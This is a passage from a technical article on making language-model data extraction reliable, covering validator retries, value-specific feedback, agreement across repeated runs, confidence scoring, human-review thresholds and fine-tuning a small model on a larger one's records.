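| Gemma 4 31B | 427 | 11.2% | 44.0% |

A fifth run, with Ministral on a hosted service, gave nearly the same result as the run on local hardware. Gemma did best partly because 30 percent of its new lists included a placeholder or a note marking the shortage.

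Across the five runs, 98 percent of the lists sent back for a retry came from documents that didn't contain enough items, so no retry could have met the minimum with true items. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose documents with few items. Still, the validator treats a short list as an error whether the model missed items or the document contained too few.

Barali and Paudel note that the error message restates the minimum, so the models' compliance is unsurprising. They did not test a retry message that also said fewer items were fine. A developer who needs retries for broken JSON can keep them and leave minimum counts out of the check.

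### Feedback about the values

A retry is more promising when the error message gives the model new information. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026), a model extracted the thicknesses of a laser's layers from scientific articles. It wrote 0.38 and 1.3 where the correct values were 3.8 and 13.0, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms, which differ by a factor of ten. The system checks each number against a plausible range and checks that the lists of materials, widths and doping levels have the same length. If a check fails, the system sends that field back to the model with the expected units, range or rule. It repairs faulty formatting without calling the model.

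Some of the clearest measurements come from tasks other than filling in records. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested two models on 50 generated text adventure games. Allowing eight calls instead of four did not help when the feedback was only the raw diagnostic message. When the feedback gave specific values for the repair, the Llama model kept improving up to six calls. Prose with the same values worked nearly as well as JSON, so the values mattered more than their format.

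The study also included 15 programming tasks. Feedback could not help with these if the visible tests missed the error, just as a schema check misses "KT418C". New information also helped the rule-discovery system by Zhao, Guan and Liu, which kept more rules when it sent the model counterexamples. However, these were rules about columns rather than corrected values.

Qian tried to improve extraction from cyberattack reports by adding retrieved text, step-by-step reasoning or both to the prompt. This raised F1 by up to 0.133 for attacker groups but changed it by at most 0.011 for vulnerabilities. The models already found most of the true vulnerabilities, and the extra context did not stop them from adding vulnerabilities from other incidents.

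The wording of error messages about values also matters. On the invoice for three drills, where the model misread the price, the message "total should be 60" would lead it to change a correct total. If the message instead states that the quantity times the price doesn't equal the total, and requests that the model read all three numbers again from the invoice, it at least directs the model back to the source.

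Database lookups have a similar problem if they only accept or reject a value. Suppose the model makes up a new employee ID on every attempt, and 5 percent of possible IDs belong to somebody. The chance that at least one of four attempts passes is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 percent

and the ID that passes almost certainly belongs to one of Marta's colleagues. Searching the directory for her name, as in retrieval, is safer.

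### Comparing several runs

The second method needs no validator. The software runs the same extraction several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the results field by field. Five runs on Marta's email might produce these values:

| Field | Values in five runs | Share with the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| `employee_name` | Marta Oduya five times | 5 of 5 |
| `employee_id` | KT418C twice, MO2207, A-1193, 30551 | 2 of 5 |
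| `severity` | high five times | 5 of 5 |
| `affected_systems` | shared drive four times, shared drive and accounts once | 4 of 5 |

The software would flag the ID, and perhaps the list of systems, for review. Repeated sampling works here because nothing in the email points to one ID over another, so the model's guesses vary. It would also have caught the wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, which differed each time.

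A system can combine agreement between runs with other conditions. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that extracts numerical results from medical studies. The system labels a number as high-confidence only if every run returns the same value, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model did not have to calculate or infer anything. Runs also count as agreeing if they all report that the value is missing.

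Free text and lists are harder to compare than an ID. Two runs can describe Marta's problem in different words or list the same systems in a different order. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similarity measure called Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED). It treats each record as a tree whose branches are fields and list entries, then pairs up the branches of two trees so that the total difference is as small as possible. Order doesn't matter, numbers have to match exactly, and texts count as similar if their meanings are close, as measured by a language model's vectors. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the records match.

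To summarise n runs, the paper first takes the average similarity over all pairs:

C = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ s(Tᵢ, Tⱼ)

where s(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) is the similarity of records i and j. It then gives a different formula for the final consistency score:

score = (1 ÷ (1 + 2σ̂))²⁰

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by the largest value it could have. This second formula depends only on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. Suppose three runs of a record differ only in the employee ID, and two records with different IDs have a similarity of 0.8:

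| Three runs | Similarities of the pairs | Average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ID each time | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same ID twice, then another | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| A new ID each time | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

As printed, the final score is perfect for a model that makes up a new ID every time and close to zero for one that gives the same ID two times out of three. The simple average is safer.

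Wang and colleagues ran 75 tasks ten times at each of nine levels of randomness, on six models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.999 for consistency of structure but 0.495 for consistency of content, and the other five models showed a similar gap. This fits the finding that schema-valid records can hold unstable values, but some tasks involved writing quizzes, where different content on each run is not an error. The scores are also hard to interpret if they come from the second formula.

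STED is also not very good at telling wrong values from reworded ones. In tests on altered records, its average similarity was 0.954 when the meaning had changed and 0.981 when only the wording had. A single score for the whole record can stay high even when one ID among many correct fields is false, so a program that must flag individual values should compare them field by field.

### How well agreement predicts errors

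In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested agreement on invoices read by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. About 27 percent of the extracted fields were wrong. The table gives the AUC of several confidence scores.

| Confidence score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 |
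| Classifier trained on all signals from one reading | 0.911 |
| The same, plus a second kind of reading | 0.928 |

Measuring agreement between repeated samples took five times as much computation as a single run and was only slightly better than using the token probabilities. The test covered 267 fields, so the difference could be due to chance.

The second kind of reading was Kumar's main idea. In the first reading, the model receives the list of fields and has to fill each one, which encourages it to invent values for absent fields. In the second, it scans the document and lists the values it finds. If a field has a value in the first reading but none in the second, that value is suspect.

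Most of the improvement came from training the classifier on 1,072 fields already marked right or wrong, which the simple scores did not use. Training on token probabilities alone raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.880. Adding the second reading raised the AUC by only 0.017, though it reduced the average error rate among accepted fields by about a third.

Qian tested agreement on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. For each type of item, Qian took the 30 percent with the highest confidence and measured how much more often those items were right than the full set. The ranges in this table cover the two models.

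| Type of item | Agreement over five runs | Model's own rating | How often the report mentions the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | +18 to +23 points | +4 to +32 points | +34 to +37 points |
| Vulnerabilities | +12 to +13 points | +6 to +11 points | +8 points |
| Attack techniques | +15 to +16 points | +7 to +8 points | −3 to −6 points |

Agreement helped in every case. Counting mentions worked best for attacker groups, probably because a report repeats the name of the group it is about. Counting failed for techniques because the models write a standard name, such as "Spearphishing Link", where the report describes a malicious link in different words.

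The models rated their confidence far too high, averaging 80 to more than 90 out of 100 when between 5 and 32 percent of the items were right. Only about 17 to 19 percent of the vulnerabilities with the highest agreement were right, compared with 5 to 6 percent overall. Qian concludes that reviewers can use confidence scores to decide what to check first, but not to decide what is true.

### Errors that repeat in every run

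Agreement between runs measures how stable a value is. If a model gives the same false value with probability q on each run, the chance that m independent runs all return it is qᵐ. For q = 0.95 and five runs, that is 77 percent. If the software always takes the most probable token, the runs will be nearly identical, and we learn almost nothing from their agreement.

False values tend to repeat when something makes one of them much more likely than the rest. A popular misconception or misleading text in the source can do this. If "accounts" is the only word in the email that looks at all like an identifier, the model may put it in the ID field every time. In the satellite tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, Qwen-plus gave the same false abort limit for all five versions of the test records. An enum without an escape value can also make false values repeat, because it leaves the model only a few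 wrong answers to choose from.

Qian's planted sentences show that repeated runs can agree closely on false entries. When a sentence in the report wrongly tied a vulnerability to the attack, the two models accepted it in 96 and 100 percent of cases. This is a somewhat unfair test of extraction, since the source supported the answer. Sentences that mentioned a vulnerability but were explicitly marked as unrelated to the case provide better evidence. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly attached one of those vulnerabilities to the attack, the error recurred in 77 percent of the repeated runs on average.

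Catching an error that the model repeats requires different evidence, such as a quote from the source, a database or a differently framed prompt. A second model can also score each field. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) warns that a model judging a whole record may overlook mistakes in some fields, while judging each field separately requires many calls. Its method, CONSTRUCT, combines the two approaches in a few calls.

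### Deciding which fields people should check

A company can use confidence scores to accept some fields automatically and send the others to a person. It then has to choose a threshold. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, starts with a common rule, which uses fields whose correctness is already known and picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + wrong fields accepted) ÷ (1 + all fields accepted) ≤ α

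where α is the highest acceptable error rate. If a threshold accepts 199 fields and 15 are wrong, the left side is 16/200, or 8 percent, which is low enough for an α of 10 percent.

Gurram tested this on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Of these fields, 49 percent were right. The confidence score combined the model's own rating, agreement over three runs and how well the receipt supported the value. To measure support, the software divided the match score by the number of places where the value appeared, so a "2" found in eight places counted an eighth as much as a "2" found in one place.

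The best practical version accepted 32.6 percent of the fields, with an average error rate of 9.7 percent. The remaining two-thirds would go to a person. The error rate met the 10 percent target only on average, and exceeded it in 45 percent of the random splits of the data.

One reason is that errors cluster. If a receipt is hard to read, many of its fields will be wrong, so a thousand fields from a few dozen receipts provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halved the effective amount of data. A much stricter version, which treated each receipt as a single unit, accepted only 6 percent of the fields on average and none in nearly half of the splits.

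Three people then checked 149 of the accepted fields without seeing the automatic verdicts and found 2 wrong, or 1.3 percent, compared with the expected 10 percent. Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic scoring, because 21 percent of the receipt fields it marked as wrong were right. Correcting for that would only reduce an error rate of 9.7 percent to about 7.7 percent, so something else must explain the rest.

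The audit covered fields that would skip human review, so it doesn't show how many errors people would catch in the fields sent to them. Qian simulated limited review but didn't measure anyone's work. Checking the 20 percent of vulnerabilities with the highest agreement would have covered 96 percent of the correct ones. For attacker groups, however, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong, so the top of the list needed at least as much checking as the rest. The three researchers on the ScrapeGraphAI team corrected real records by hand, but they checked every value rather than a flagged selection.

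A real test would give reviewers the flagged fields with their sources, then record how long they took and which errors they missed. It would also need a comparison group that checks the same number of randomly chosen fields, to show how much the flags help.

### Training a small model on a larger one's records

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 25,000 web pages with their prompts and schemas. GPT-5-nano produced the target records, so the small model (the *student*) learned to imitate the larger one (the *teacher*). The researchers compared the student's records with the teacher's on 2,714 test pages.

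| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B before training | After training | Qwen3-30B-A3B, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid records | 79.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Extra fields per record | 2.64 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Missing fields per record | 1.90 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Value score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The student learned the structure well and returned fewer extra fields than a much larger model. Part of that advantage comes from training in the teacher's style, which the larger model did not have. The researchers did not use constrained decoding, which would have blocked many of the extra fields without any training if the schema barred them.

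The value score also rose but remained low. It gives text partial credit for matching words and is unreliable for short strings such as names, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 54 percent of the values were wrong.

The test also measures agreement with the teacher, whose values needed correction about a third of the time. A student that copies the teacher's invented values therefore scores better than one that correctly returns null. On the 100 records that people had corrected, the student scored 0.45 and the teacher 0.64. Those records did not overlap with the training data, unlike the main test set.

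Training could also teach models to abstain. The examples would need to include sources that lack some of the requested values, with null as the correct answer and a schema that allows it. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed could apply to each field, so that an invented value scores lower than a null.

Ordinary training for reasoning may make models less likely to abstain. Barali and Paudel cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that such training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. The benchmark does not test records, but its result is consistent with the longer padded lists that Qwen3.5-9B wrote when it reasoned first.

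To make good training examples for abstention, someone has to confirm that the value is absent. Brach and colleagues' annotators did this when they replaced unsupported values with null, but they corrected only 100 records, while the teacher model produced 25,000 automatically.
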